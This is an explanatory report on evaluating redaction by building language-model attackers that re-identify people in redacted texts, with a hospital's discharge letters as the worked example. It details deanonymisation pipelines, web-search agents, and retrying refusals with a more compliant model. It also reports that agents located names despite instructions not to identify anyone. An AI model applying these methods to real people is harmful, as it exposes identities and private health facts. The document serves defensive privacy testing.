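The available methods for checking whether a model has seen a given text are poor. They mostly measure how well the model predicts the text. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) cites evaluations in which training texts were hard to tell apart from other texts and small changes of wording changed the result. Outsiders also cannot check the training data of closed models, because developers do not disclose it. Even a search for exact copies would miss some contamination. According to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), masked or altered copies of test items in the training data can raise a model's score almost as much as unaltered ones.

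The safest approach is to use texts newer than the model, as Ochs and Habernal did with the videos. The tester has to compare the date of each text with the training date of every model in the test, including any that a provider updates during the work. If the attacker can search the web, the tester also has to block the page that holds the original. A new text may still describe an old event that the model's training data covered in other texts.

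As another check, the tester can run the attack without the document, giving the model only a label, such as a case number, and asking the same questions. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes such a run on a legal test in which a model picks the correct statement of a cited case's ruling from five options. Given only the citation, Gemini 3.8 Flash was right 74.4% of the time, against 20% by chance, so it clearly already had information about many of the cases.

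But a model can memorize an answer without relying on it. In the same study, the researchers replaced the case names and citations in the full passages with invented ones. The scores of models built specifically for such decisions fell by only 0.5 to 2.2 percentage points, so these models could work out most answers from the passage. A high score without the document therefore means that memory could explain the result, and a tester can check whether it does by running the test again with changed details.

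Redaction removes the name, so changing only the name has no effect. The tester has to change the clues that remain, for example by moving Farrow to another town and making him a boat builder who fell from a mast. If the model still answers "Edwin Farrow", it cannot be reasoning from the details in the letter.

Wholly invented people serve as a control for lucky guesses. When the Czech notices gave no clue to a name, the attacking model suggested common ones such as Jan Novák. If the person really was called Jan Novák, he would have counted as exposed even though the notice revealed nothing about him. If the model guesses the names of invented people correctly just as often, its successes on real people are probably luck. If the model can search the web, any real person it names as the subject of an invented letter has been misidentified.

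### Linked profiles and split histories

Some people publish the link between their online account and their real name. Lermen and colleagues selected Hacker News users whose profiles listed their LinkedIn pages, used a language model to remove names, web addresses and other direct identifiers, and tested whether an attacker could restore the link. The answers are reliable, but these users had never tried to hide their identities, and they probably wrote more freely about their jobs and home towns than people who try to stay anonymous.

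Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that this inflates the share of people the attacker finds. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should still carry over to ordinary profiles, since a cautious attacker should not guess wrongly more often there. Even if they are right, the attacker's claims about ordinary profiles would be less likely to be correct. For example, if it names 60 people correctly and 6 wrongly out of 100 easy profiles, 91% of its claims are correct. If it names 10 correctly and 6 wrongly out of 100 harder profiles, 63% are correct.

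Few people link their accounts, so Lermen and colleagues also split single Reddit histories in two and had the attacker match the halves. This yields thousands of cases, including people who never revealed their names. But someone writing under one account keeps the same habits and interests, whereas someone with a secret second account may use it for different subjects. To make the task harder, the researchers left a one-year gap between the halves. Split histories are useful for testing whether an attacker can link two texts by the same author, but less useful for discharge letters, which doctors write about patients.

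### Synthetic texts

Researchers who invent the people in their test texts know the true answers and put no real person's privacy at risk. In *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*, Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to create 300 profiles with eight attributes each, including age, income and birthplace. They then instructed language models to write as these people in simulated Reddit discussions without ever stating an attribute outright. The resulting dataset, SynthPAI, contains 7,823 comments. In a test, 40 people could tell them from real comments only 51.9% of the time.

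A human labeller checked which attributes each comment revealed, and the researchers kept a label only if it agreed with the profile. This removes misleading clues, which probably helps the attacker. Even so, accuracy across 18 models was about 10% lower than in the earlier study of real Reddit users, and the best model, GPT-4, reached 76%. Yukhymenko and colleagues think one reason is that real people sometimes state their age or town, which the simulated ones may not do. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that the simulated users also have shorter posts and thinner histories than real ones, so an attacker has less to read. The ranking of the models stayed much the same, so SynthPAI is better for comparing attackers than for estimating how many people are at risk.

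Its profiles cannot show how rare a combination of attributes is, because they are not a sample of a real population. Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *RAT-Bench*, started from US census records instead. For each record they picked five of nine details, such as state, date of birth, race and occupation, and kept the record only if those five would identify the right person with a probability above 90%. They then added an invented direct identifier, such as a name or phone number, and had GPT-4.1 write a medical conversation, a meeting or a chatbot session that mentioned all six.

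After redaction, GPT-4.1 tries to infer the details. A person counts as re-identified if the model recovers the direct identifier, or if the indirect identifiers it recovers give more than a one-in-five chance of picking the right person from the US population. The texts come in three versions, which state the details in standard form, state them in an unusual form such as slang, or only imply them.

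| People re-identified after redaction | Standard form | Unusual form | Implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| No redaction | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Presidio | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| Azure, a commercial Microsoft service | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1 with a general redaction prompt | 26% | 58% | 19% |
| Average of the one-pass tools | 44% | 69% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1, repeated, knowing which details to hide | 2% | 18% | 18% |
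| GPT-4.1, repeated, with Presidio's general list | 56% | 84% | 26% |

Azure got its low rates partly by deleting harmless text. The last two rows show how much a redactor gains from knowing which details the attacker will look for. They come from a method in which GPT-4.1 attacks the text, removes the clues it used, and repeats. In the easiest texts, this left 2% of people exposed when GPT-4.1 had the exact list of details, and 56% when it had a general list. The 2% makes the method look better than it is, because the final attacker was also GPT-4.1.

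When the identifying details were implied, GPT-4.1 re-identified only 32% of people even without redaction. The low rate of 28% after redaction therefore means that the tools removed very little, not that they protected people well. A better attacker might have found many more people both before and after redaction.

A hospital's rates could be lower than these, because every person in RAT-Bench is easy to single out from the original text and not every patient is. They could also be higher, because Krčo and colleagues measure the risk against the whole US population, and details that fit a thousand Americans may fit only one person in Ardmouth.

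GPT-4.1 also wrote the texts that it later attacked. Ochs and Habernal warn about such overlaps. If the writing and attacking models both tend to name characters James Smith, the attacker can guess the name correctly without any clue from the redacted text. Synthetic texts can also make an attacker seem less successful than it would be on real ones, because they may lack the links between a person's circumstances and wording that real writing contains. Synthetic patients also have no workshop websites or newspaper reports for the attacker to find.

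### Private data, tested inside an institution

Ochs and Habernal conclude that researchers can settle how much information redacted text leaks only by using private data, which public researchers cannot work with openly. They asked their university's ethics board to let them redact and attack leaked documents. The board refused, partly because the people in the documents had not consented and partly because a successful attack could expose people in texts that are already public.

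A hospital does not face the same obstacle with its own records. *DIRI* ran such a test on notes from Weill Cornell Medicine, and its attack had a 9% success rate on notes redacted by the most effective of three tools. But outsiders cannot repeat the attack or inspect the notes, so they have to trust an institution that may want to publish.

The answer key can also be wrong, even when experts write it. Palacios and colleagues studied 100 cancer notes from Texas Children's Hospital in which three trained annotators had marked 5,322 identifying details. Language models also redacted 414 items that the annotators had not marked, and the scoring program counted these as errors. An expert reviewed 49 of them, all from the ten notes with the largest disagreement, and found that every one was a real identifier. Many were local abbreviations and building names, such as "TCH" for the hospital. An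 incomplete key distorts an attack test in a similar way, because a correct inference counts as a mistake if the key omits the fact.

### A source for the hospital letters

The hospital that treated Farrow uses its own 300 letters. They are a random sample of what it wants to publish, which no public or synthetic collection could be, and they have never been online. The patient database supplies the names and links each letter to its patient. It does not reliably record what patients told staff in confidence, so two clerks separately read each original, list the addictions, mental illnesses and other confidences in it, and then resolve any differences between their lists. When the attacker's output includes a claim that is not on the final list, a clerk checks the original before marking the claim wrong.

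The attacking model's provider must not train it on the letters. Palacios and colleagues ran their model under a contract that barred the provider from keeping prompts or training on them, and the hospital requires the same. Searching the web also requires care, because a query such as "organ builder fell chapel Ardmouth" gives details from a letter to the search company before the hospital has decided to publish anything.

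Before using the real letters, the hospital tests its attacker on RAT-Bench's medical conversations. If the attacker fails on the easy ones with no redaction, something is wrong with the setup. The clerks also write 30 letters about invented patients with plausible jobs and accidents, redact them by the same rules and mix them in with the 300. The stranger's correct answer for each invented patient is "don't know". At $4 a letter, these add $120 to the cost of the stranger's attack.

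## Building the language-model attacker

The hospital now has 300 letters with known answers and a description of two attackers, the stranger and the acquaintance, but it still has to build them. The simplest attacker is one question to one model. A tester can strengthen it by asking repeatedly, giving the model a list of candidates to choose from, or letting it search the web.

### One question to one model

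Staab and colleagues introduced this design in a 2023 study of Reddit comments. They put all of a user's comments inside one fixed set of instructions and asked the model for three guesses at each attribute, best guess first. GPT-4's three guesses included the right answer 95% of the time. Its first guess was right for 98% of the sex labels but only 62.5% of the incomes.

Those models are long out of date, but the experiment still shows how much the choice of model matters. Given the same prompt and comments, the smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 got 51% of the attributes right, the largest got 66%, and GPT-4 got 85.5%. A tester who used only the smallest model would have badly underestimated how much could be inferred from the comments.

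Staab and colleagues then removed places, ages, dates and similar details with a commercial tool and asked GPT-4 again. Its accuracy on location fell from 86% to 55%. The tool worked best on plain statements. Accuracy fell from 85% to 44% for the attributes that human labellers had found easiest, but only from 78% to 64% for those that took some reasoning.

A single question is a reasonable test for attributes, but a model without a search tool can name only people it read about in training. Wen and Li (2026) measured how often models can do this in *AgentDoxx*. They collected public details about 822 real people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum for public question-and-answer sessions. A language model wrote an invented interview around each person's details, and reviewers removed the direct identifiers. Three recent models that anyone can download named 15% to 28% of the people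 from memory. GPT-4.1 Mini, an older and smaller model, named 2.8%. Many of the 822 were journalists, filmmakers and company founders, so the rate for hospital patients should be far lower.

### Asking more than once

A model's answers vary from run to run, so repeated attempts may recover text that the first one missed. Charpentier and Lison used this variation when restoring masked words in court judgments. Their program uses each filled gap as a clue for the next, so an early mistake can spoil later answers. Single runs with general background documents restored between 10.5% and 12.1% of the gaps, depending on the order in which the program filled them. Combining about a dozen runs in different orders and keeping the answer with the highest total probability raised this to 14.5%, a modest gain for roughly twelve times the computing.

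Repeated runs also make it easier to overstate the attack's success by accident. If ten runs produce ten names and one is right, a tester who knows the answer may be tempted to count a success, even though a real attacker would have no way to choose among them. The language-model attacker must therefore choose one answer by a rule that does not use the correct one, such as taking the name that most runs produce.

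Agreement between runs is some evidence that a name is right, but the runs share a model and usually a search engine, so they can also produce the same wrong name.

### Choosing from a list of candidates

An attacker who has a list of candidates can compare the text with each of them. Lermen and colleagues built such an attack. Using the linked profiles described in the previous section, they searched about 89,000 accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, for those belonging to the owners of 987 LinkedIn pages. They call the attack's four steps extract, search, reason and calibrate.

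In the extract step, a language model reads everything a forum user has posted and writes a short biographical profile. It does the same for each LinkedIn page so that the profiles can be compared.

The search step has to cut 89,000 candidates to few enough for a model to read. A program turns every profile into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For each LinkedIn profile, it keeps the 100 accounts with the closest embeddings.

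In the reason step, a cheap model reads the 100 candidates and picks one or none. GPT-5.2, a stronger and more expensive model, then examines only the chosen pair, which keeps the cost down.

In the calibrate step, GPT-5.2 gives each match a confidence score, and the attacker accepts only matches above a threshold. A higher threshold removes wrong matches but also loses some right ones. Lermen and colleagues therefore report recall (the share of the 987 people the attacker finds) at a fixed precision (the share of accepted matches that are right).

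| Attack | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Older matching method, no language model in the matching | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Search and reasoning, low effort | 55.0% | 36.0% |
| Search and reasoning, high effort | 54.2% | 45.1% |

At 99% precision, the full attack correctly identified about 445 people and made four or five mistakes. The embeddings alone often ranked the right account near the top of the list but could not distinguish it from similar ones. Reasoning helped most with this when the attacker had to be nearly certain. Extra reasoning effort raised recall by nine points at 99% precision but made no difference at 90%. However, all 987 people had an account in the pool, and precision would fall if many did not.

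The search step also limits how many correct matches the attacker can make. When Lermen and colleagues matched split Reddit histories, they kept the 15 closest candidates for each. The correct match was on the shortlist about 80% of the time, and reasoning could not recover the other 20%. A tester can measure this limit by counting how often the correct match reaches the shortlist.

A larger pool makes the task somewhat harder. Recall at 90% precision fell from 68% with 1,000 candidate accounts to 55% with 89,000. The amount of text mattered more. When the attackers had only film reviews, they found 3% of the users who had discussed one film in both halves of their data, and 48% of those who had discussed ten or more. A discharge letter is much shorter than a forum history, so the hospital should not expect rates like those in the table, although a letter may contain more identifying details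 per line.

The same confidence score can correspond to different levels of accuracy in different models. Wen and Li asked their attackers to label each name from very low to very high confidence. For the six strongest set-ups, keeping only "high" and "very high" answers raised precision from 18–45% to 89–97%. But Gemini 3.1 Pro was right only 44% of the time when it gave a name "high" confidence, against 97% for "very high". The tester has to set the threshold separately for each model, using texts that are not part of the final test.

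### Letting the model search the web

The stranger who wants to identify Farrow has no list of candidates, so a tester needs an agent, a model that can query a search engine, read the results and decide what to look up next.

Lermen and colleagues tested their agent on redacted summaries of the posts of 338 Hacker News users. It named 226 users (67%) correctly and 25 wrongly, a precision of 90%, and abstained on 86. The agent cost between one and four dollars per user. It did less well on 36 Reddit users who had asked for career advice, naming nine correctly and one wrongly. With direct identifiers removed, many of these users' posts contained only generic remarks about software jobs.

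This kind of agent is harder to study than the four-step attack. It produces one result instead of a precision-recall curve. Nobody outside the search company can see how the search engine ranks pages, so it is unclear how much of the success comes from the model and how much from the search engine.

Wen and Li partly separated the two by running four models with and without the same search tool. Search improved precision and recall for all four. The five best set-ups all used search and identified 47% to 48% of the 822 people. Finding the right page was the hard part. When the person's name appeared anywhere in the search results, the attackers gave the right answer 91% of the time, but even the best searcher brought up the name for only 53% of the people.

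Search also makes the attack more expensive. Providers usually charge by the token, or word fragment, and Kimi K3, one of the best attackers, read about 1,700 tokens per interview without search and about 54,000 with it. A slower attacker is not necessarily better, since the five best set-ups scored almost the same but took between 41 and 258 seconds per interview.

### The Anthropic interviews

Researchers have also attacked a real release without knowing the subjects' names. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 partly redacted interviews in which an AI interviewer asked professionals how they use AI at work. The 125 scientists interviewed described recent research projects, and such a description can be enough to find the published paper.

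Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, first had a model pick out the 24 scientists who seemed to be discussing published work. An agent then searched for the publications and rated each match, and Li repeated the runs until no new match with very high confidence appeared. Li read the interviews and papers side by side for the seven such matches and accepted six. Each attempt cost less than fifty cents and took about four minutes. Some of the six were theses, which identify the interviewee because they have a single author, but a match to a paper with several authors only narrows the candidates to that group.

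Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on 33 of the scientists, and it produced the nine plausible names already described. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (*From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, 2026) accepted six matches, but they could not tell whether these were the same people as Li's six, because neither team published names.

Wen and Li attacked all 1,250 interviews. The first pass gave 124 confident answers, but in 60 of them the agent had found Anthropic's own dataset instead of a person. They then repeated the search for each named person up to four times and accepted a name only if it came up in at least three runs. This left 43 people, or 3.4% of the interviews.

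None of these counts is a measured success rate. The researchers compared methods, timelines and team structures in detail, so many of the matches are probably right. But a colleague from the same laboratory could fit most of those details, and a checker with a candidate in mind may notice similarities more easily than differences. When Li sent Anthropic some of the matches, Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to have their interviews published, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

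The failures are also hard to interpret, because Lermen and colleagues report "refusals or abstentions" as a single number, 22 of their 33 scientists. An agent abstains after searching and finding nobody it is sure of, but it may refuse without searching, so the number does not show how many of the 22 were hard to identify.

### Refusals that look like protection

Refusals can make a redacted text appear safer than it is. In the 2023 experiment, Google's models refused 10.7% of the requests and Meta's refused none. Many of the refusals involved comments about sensitive subjects such as domestic violence, which may have set off a different safety filter. A model testing a hospital's letters could likewise refuse most often on those about addiction or mental illness, which are the ones the hospital most needs to test.

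A low score can come from refusals or from lack of skill. Ko and colleagues gave models pairs of small tables in which exactly one person appeared in both. In the version with places and times, GPT-5 found the person in 90% of cases. When the researchers named a target and asked for that person's record, GPT-5's success rate fell to 65%, and it refused 25% of the requests. When no target was named, o4-mini never refused but found the person in only 40% of cases because it was worse at matching.

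An agent may also find the name and withhold it. Wen and Li took 143 interviews that at least one attacker had solved and told the agents not to identify anyone. Average accuracy fell from 75% to 22%, but in 37% of cases where the agent gave no name, the right name had appeared in its search results. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified nobody correctly under this instruction, yet its searches brought up the right person in 62% of the interviews.

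The tester should therefore sort answers into right names, wrong names, "don't know", refusals and technical errors, and keep the search logs. The tester should retry refusals with another model, because a real attacker can choose one that complies. In these studies, model safeguards did not reliably stop such attacks. If some refusals remain, the tester should report the result both with and without them. Duong and colleagues found that how declined answers were treated could decide whether one redaction method counted as measurably better than another.

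### Too little effort, a poor prompt or missing tools

Many models have a setting for how much they reason before answering, and a tester who leaves it low to save money may miss a lot of leakage. In Wen and Li's tests, GPT-5 Mini identified 25% of the people at its lowest setting and 39% at a high one, where it also read seventeen times as many tokens. GPT-5.6 Terra, a newer model, went from 39% with reasoning switched off to 48% with reasoning. Its 39% matched GPT-5 Mini's best result in a tenth of the time, so switching to a better model can be a faster way to improve results than raising the reasoning setting.

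More reasoning helps the attacker little when its background documents lack relevant information. Charpentier and Lison replaced their model with a reasoning version that took about 25 times as long to run. When the background documents included the original judgments, the reasoning version restored 57% of the gaps, compared with 49% for the earlier model. With only general background, the gain was less than one percentage point.

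To check whether the attacker's effort setting was too low, a tester can rerun a random sample of the texts at the next higher setting. If the attack succeeds more often, the results from the lower setting understate the privacy risk.

The prompt also affects how often a model identifies someone. Ko and colleagues gave GPT-5 the same pairs of tables with either an ordinary business question or a direct request to find the person who appeared in both. GPT-5 made the link in 13% of cases when answering the business question and in 85% when asked directly. Testers should therefore ask the attacker plainly for a name. They should also include the redaction rule in the prompt.

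Writing a good prompt usually takes several attempts. If the tester makes those attempts on the test letters, the final prompt may fit those letters unusually well, and the results may overstate the risk to other letters. Lermen and colleagues avoided this in their largest Reddit experiment by tuning the attack on one set of users and reporting results on another.

Evaluators can use search logs to tell whether an agent failed to find the right name or failed to pick it from the results. If the name never appeared in the results, the agent needs better queries or a better search engine. If it appeared and the agent chose someone else, the agent needs a stronger model or more time to reason. The logs also show technical faults, such as a search tool that returned an error on every call while the agent kept answering from memory.

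Deciding when to stop adding runs is harder. A success rate that still rises with each new run suggests that more are needed, as does disagreement between models. In *AgentDoxx*, the best single set-up identified 48% of the 822 people, but at least one set-up identified 506 of them, or 62%. When Duong and colleagues switched the attacking model, 124 of 504 comparisons between redacted texts changed. Nearly all of these changes were in whether a difference was statistically clear, and only five reversed its direction. A test with one model can miss many identifiable people, although each extra model also adds wrong names.

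### Positive controls

A positive control is a case where a working attacker should succeed. The tester runs it with the same model, prompt and settings as the real test. If the attacker fails on the control, its failures on the redacted letters are very weak evidence that the redaction protects privacy.

The most obvious control is to run the same attack on the original text. Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant*, ran one attribute-inference attack on a set of online posts before and after several kinds of anonymisation. The attacker got 35% of the attributes right on the best-protected version, which was more than half of its 65% accuracy on the originals. Anonymisation did not reduce the attacker's accuracy on income, which was 74% on the originals and 75% on the version with the best overall protection. Either the clues to income were still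 there, or the attacker had never needed them because it was guessing a common value.

The original letter is too easy a control for names, because the model only has to copy "Mr Edwin Farrow" from the text. This control still catches refusals, letters cut off halfway and answers that the scoring program cannot parse, but it does not test whether the model can identify anyone from clues.

For that, the tester has to plant cases that contain no name but enough clues to find one. They need to look like the other test texts, so that the attacker treats them the same way. They should also vary in difficulty: one might need a single search, while another might need details from two different websites. The hospital can use volunteers with real jobs and real traces on the web but invented illnesses, since a wholly invented patient would have no traces to find.

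### Why simple attackers belong in the test

A capable language model does not always outperform older methods. Ko and colleagues compared the two on the Netflix data. They gave each attacker a few slightly altered ratings by one subscriber and tested whether it could find that subscriber among 1,000. With eight ratings, every method was right at least 97% of the time. With only two, the matching method that Narayanan and Shmatikov published in 2008 found 56% to 60% of the subscribers, depending on its settings. GPT-5 found 79%, but Claude 4.5 found only 53%, and its results varied widely between samples. A tester who used only Claude would therefore have reported less leakage than the 2008 method found.

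Attackers can rank very differently on free text. In the Hacker News experiment, the older method, which compares lists of skills, employers and cities, found almost nobody. Simple attackers are still worth running because they cost almost nothing, never refuse and give the same answer every time, and a leak they find is as real as one a language model finds. They also find mistakes that a model may overlook in a long text, such as a surname that the clerks blacked out four times but left visible the fifth.

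### The attackers for the hospital letters

The hospital picks two leading models from different developers. It draws 40 practice letters from the 1,700 outside its sample and uses them to write the prompts, choose the reasoning effort and set a confidence threshold for each model. It finalizes all three before using the 300 letters in the sample.

| | Stranger | Acquaintance |
|---|---|---|
| Simple attacker | A program looks in each redacted letter for the patient's own name and address | A program ranks all 2,000 letters by the rare words they share with the clerk's notes |
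| Cheap model attack | Each model answers one question per letter, without tools, five times | Embeddings pick the 50 letters closest to the notes |
| Main attack | Each model searches the web twice per letter, at high effort | Each model reads the 50 letters twice, picks one or none, and checks its choice |
| Larger budget | 20 letters at up to $200 each | 20 patients at up to $200 each |
| Final answer | The name most runs agree on, or "don't know" | The letter most runs agree on, or "don't know" |
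| Positive controls | 20 original letters, and 20 letters about volunteers | 20 sets of notes that repeat a sentence from the letter |

All model runs on one letter or patient have to fit within the $4 budget. With the larger $200 budget, the hospital keeps adding runs and longer searches until ten in a row produce no new candidate or the money is spent. The main attacks, their controls and the 30 letters about invented patients cost at most about $10,700, not counting the practice runs.

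The volunteers are hospital staff who live in the area. The clerks write each of them a discharge letter in which the illness is made up but the age, town and job are real. Each letter also includes one real detail that appears on a public website, such as a prize for growing leeks. The clerks redact these letters by the same rules as the others. If the stranger cannot find the leek grower, the hospital fixes the attacker before it draws any conclusion about Farrow.

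In Farrow's case, the single question will probably return only what is already in the letter, that he is a man of 61 who builds organs. The web agent might find the workshop's staff page, which would narrow the candidates to two, and then a newspaper report of the fall. The acquaintance's notes read "Edwin Farrow, 61, of Ardmouth, makes organs for churches, had a fall at work", and the models have to use them to find his letter among 2,000, though the simple program may find it first.

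The hospital signs the same terms with the search company as with the model providers, so that none of them may keep the queries. The hospital itself saves every query, result and answer. A clerk who knows the true names reads the log of every refusal and "don't know" answer, and marks those in which the right name had already appeared.

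## Scoring the attacker's guesses

Suppose that 15 of the hospital's 300 sampled patients told staff about an addiction. An attacker that answers "no addiction" for every patient without reading the letters is right about 285 of them, or 95%, but has learned nothing. A better attacker uses the letters to identify 12 patients as having an addiction and is right about ten of them. It is right about 293 patients in total, or 98%. It has exposed ten people, but its accuracy is less than three percentage points higher.

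Precision and recall describe the second attacker better. Its precision is 83%, because 10 of its 12 claims were right, and its recall is 67%, because it found 10 of the 15 patients. The first attacker's recall is zero.

### Measuring the prior

The hospital measures the prior by asking the same model the same question without the released text. The simulated acquaintance still gets the clerk's notes, because a real acquaintance would know those things anyway.

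A model's guess without a text can depend on trivial features of the question, such as its wording and the order of the options. When Duong and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini for the sex of a person it had read nothing about, it mostly picked whichever option came first. It gave the true answer an average probability of about .50 when that answer came first in four of eight orderings, and about .87 when it came first in seven. They therefore gave both orders equal weight in their main results. When they replaced "Subject A" in the question with the phrase that the text used for the patient, the average prior on a set of medical texts rose from .49 to .54.

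### Clues about a person and patterns in a population

Some correct guesses come from general patterns. Suppose the clerks had also blacked out what Edwin Farrow told Dr Amin about his drinking. The letter would still say that he became shaky and confused on his third day in hospital, which is typical of alcohol withdrawal. A model could infer heavy drinking from this clue, or it could guess it only because many men of his age drink. In the second case it would be filling in the blank from population statistics, which statisticians call imputation.

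Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, tested how much of a successful attack is imputation, which means predicting a missing value from similar data without using the model. They studied attacks on models trained on tables of personal records. The attacker knows most of a person's record and uses the model to guess the missing value. For race in US census data, always guessing the most common value was right 78% of the time, imputation 82%, and the best attack 83%. Two other attacks were right only 6% of the time. An attacker using the earlier attacks therefore learned little or nothing from the model that imputation could not have provided.

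One reply, which Jayaraman and Evans credit to the computer scientist Graham Cormode, is that the person may still be harmed. A pattern that lets somebody guess a private fact more accurately is a privacy risk even for people whose records were not in the data. Another of their experiments supports this. They used records from Texas hospitals, in which about 28% of patients were Hispanic, and had attackers pick the 100 patients most likely to be Hispanic. An attacker with 5,000 similar records was right about 62 of them by imputation, and about 64 with full access to the model. With only 50 similar records, the attacker was right about 24 by imputation and about 50 with full access, having learned the pattern from the model.

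A release of 2,000 letters can also harm people it doesn't describe. For example, an insurer might learn from it that organ builders often drink, and raise the premium of one who has never been a patient. Redacting Farrow's letter more heavily would not prevent this, so the hospital should score what the letter reveals about the patient separately from what the collection reveals about groups. To score the letter, it can ask the model about addiction once with only the patient's age, sex and injury, and once with the whole letter. The difference between the two results shows how much the rest of the letter reveals about the patient. The hospital should consider patterns across the whole collection when it decides who should receive the letters.

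### The gain over the prior

Duong and colleagues score each guess by how far the text moves the attacker from its prior towards certainty. If π is the probability the attacker gave the true answer without the text, and p is the probability it gives with the text, then

> gain = (p − π) ÷ (1 − π)

A gain of 0 means the text added nothing, and a gain of 1 means the attacker is certain of the truth. Here are some invented values for the hospital.

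| True fact | π | p | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farrow has an addiction | .12 | .90 | .89 |
| Another patient has none | .88 | .95 | .58 |
| A patient speaks English | .95 | .97 | .40 |
| The letter is about Farrow | 1 in 300,000 | 1 in 75 | .01 |

For Farrow's addiction, the text raised the attacker's probability by .78 out of a possible .88. The third row shows a weakness of the formula. When the prior is close to 1, a change of two percentage points produces a large gain. Duong and colleagues therefore left out cases with a high prior, about a quarter of the total. In one collection this removed everyone whose relationship status was "single", because the model guessed that by default. The average over the remaining cases is useful for comparing redaction methods, but it does not measure the risk to a whole population.

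The last row shows the opposite problem. Narrowing 300,000 people to 75 gives the attacker 12 of the 18.2 bits needed to identify Farrow, but the gain is almost zero because the attacker still cannot name him. The hospital should therefore also record how many candidates remain when the attacker is guessing a name.

If the hospital averages the gain over all 300 patients, the 285 without an addiction will dominate the result, which can hide the gain for the 15 who have one. Jayaraman and Evans argue that the privacy risk is greatest for people with a rare value, and that the important question is whether an attacker can confidently pick out some of them. The hospital should at least average the two groups separately.

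### Edits that mislead the attacker

The gain is negative if the text makes the attacker less confident in the truth. Duong and colleagues count negative gains as zero in their main score because, they reason, such a text has leaked nothing. They then built an editing program to show the flaw in this rule.

The experiment started with 1,249 short patient descriptions from medical exam questions, from which a program had already removed names and similar details. One editing program blacked out the remaining words that revealed a person's sex. The trap program replaced the same words with their opposite-sex counterparts, such as "he" for "she" and "husband" for "wife". GPT-4o-mini then guessed each person's sex, and guessed again after being told about the swap.

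| Measure | Blacked out | Swapped | Swapped, rule known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 67.6% | 25.8% | 80.5% |
| Average gain, losses counted as zero | .50 | .24 | .65 |
| Brier score | .24 | .72 | .15 |
| Log loss | 1.3 | 14.5 | 0.6 |
| Distance of AUC from .5 | .24 | .32 | .38 |
| Answers that moved off the prior | 90% | 98% | about 96% |

By the first four measures, the swap protects people far better than blacking out, and it had the best score of the eight versions compared. But once the model was given the rule, the average probability it assigned to the true sex rose from .252 to .769. Anyone can reverse the swap, so the information was still in the text. The .769 reflects how well this model applied the rule, and a better attacker could get closer to 1.

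The first four measures fail because they depend only on p, the probability the attacker gives to the true answer. The Brier score is the average of (1 − p)², and log loss is the average of −ln p. Both are sound measures of prediction, and a high value means that the attacker predicted badly. But a tester who treats bad prediction as privacy will favor any edit that fools the attacker. Log loss gives such edits the most extreme scores, because it grows without limit as p approaches zero. In 69% of the swapped cases, the model gave the true sex a probability below 1%.

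AUC here is the probability that the attacker rates a randomly chosen man as more likely to be male than a randomly chosen woman, so random guessing gives .5. For the swapped texts it was .18, which means the attacker could tell men and women apart quite well but had the labels reversed. Scoring by distance from .5 in either direction counts this as leakage, and the swap drops from first place to sixth of eight.

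The last row of the table counts every answer that moved more than five percentage points from the prior, towards or away from the truth. This measure also detects the swap, but it counts all misleading edits as leaks, even those that nobody can undo. If the clerks chose "he" or "she" by tossing a coin for each letter, the edits would mislead some readers, but knowing about the coin would not help anyone recover the truth.

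Telling the attacker the rule is the most direct check, but it does not always make the attack stronger. When Duong and colleagues explained four ordinary editing methods to the model, it gave the true sex a lower probability than before in all four cases. A real attacker could ignore an unhelpful explanation, so the hospital should run part of the test without the rule and report whichever attack does better.

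Ordinary redaction misleads attackers too. On the same medical texts, all but one of the ordinary methods left about a quarter of the answers below the prior, up from 14% before editing. For the best-known rewriting program among them, which replaces "he" and "she" with "they", such answers made up about a third of the apparent improvement. More of these answers were about women than men, because the model tended to guess "male" when the text gave no clue. A tester who saw only the lower accuracy might conclude that the program protected women especially well.

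Paudel, Mandal and colleagues, in *Sanitization or Deception?* (2026), propose measuring the attacker's confidence as well as its accuracy. In one example, a man wants to hide his sex, and an editing model replaces a male emoji with a female one. The attacker now guesses wrong, but with the same confidence as before. The researchers had three language models edit synthetic online conversations, once to hide a person's income, sex, age or relationship status, and once to mislead about it. A separate run of Llama 3.3 then guessed each attribute and gave its confidence.

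The first measure of leakage compares the attacker's accuracy with a prior for the topic of the conversation, and the second compares its average stated confidence with the same prior. If half the people discussing a topic are married and the attacker is right about 80% of them, the first measure is log₂(0.8 ÷ 0.5), or 0.68 bits. Telling the editing models to hide an attribute lowered both measures. Telling them to mislead the attacker lowered accuracy further, but for two of the three models it did not clearly lower confidence.

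Paudel and colleagues sometimes describe this as an increase in confidence, but they tested for a decrease, and failing to find one doesn't show an increase because confidence may not have changed. The third editing model, DeepSeek-R1-32B, did lower confidence for three of the four attributes even when told to mislead. The confidence figures also come from the attacker itself and can be badly calibrated. Still, a fall in accuracy without a fall in confidence is a useful warning that the edit may have added a false clue.

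False clues can also cause harm. A letter that gives the wrong sex could spoil medical research. An attacker who confidently names the other organ builder in Ardmouth wrongly attributes Farrow's drinking to him, so a wrong name is not a sign of successful protection.

### How stable the comparison is

A hospital choosing between two redaction methods will want to know whether another attacker would have ranked them the same way. Duong and colleagues compared 504 verdicts across three families of attacker models, and found that switching families changed 124 of them but reversed only five.

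When two redaction methods score closely, the choice of attacker model can change which one appears to leak less. On court judgments, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3 recovered slightly more from blacked-out words than from neutral rewriting, by .022 and .042 on the gain scale, while Llama 3.1 recovered .023 less. All three differences were statistically clear. A hospital that tested with only one of these models could have drawn a firm conclusion that a test with another would have reversed.

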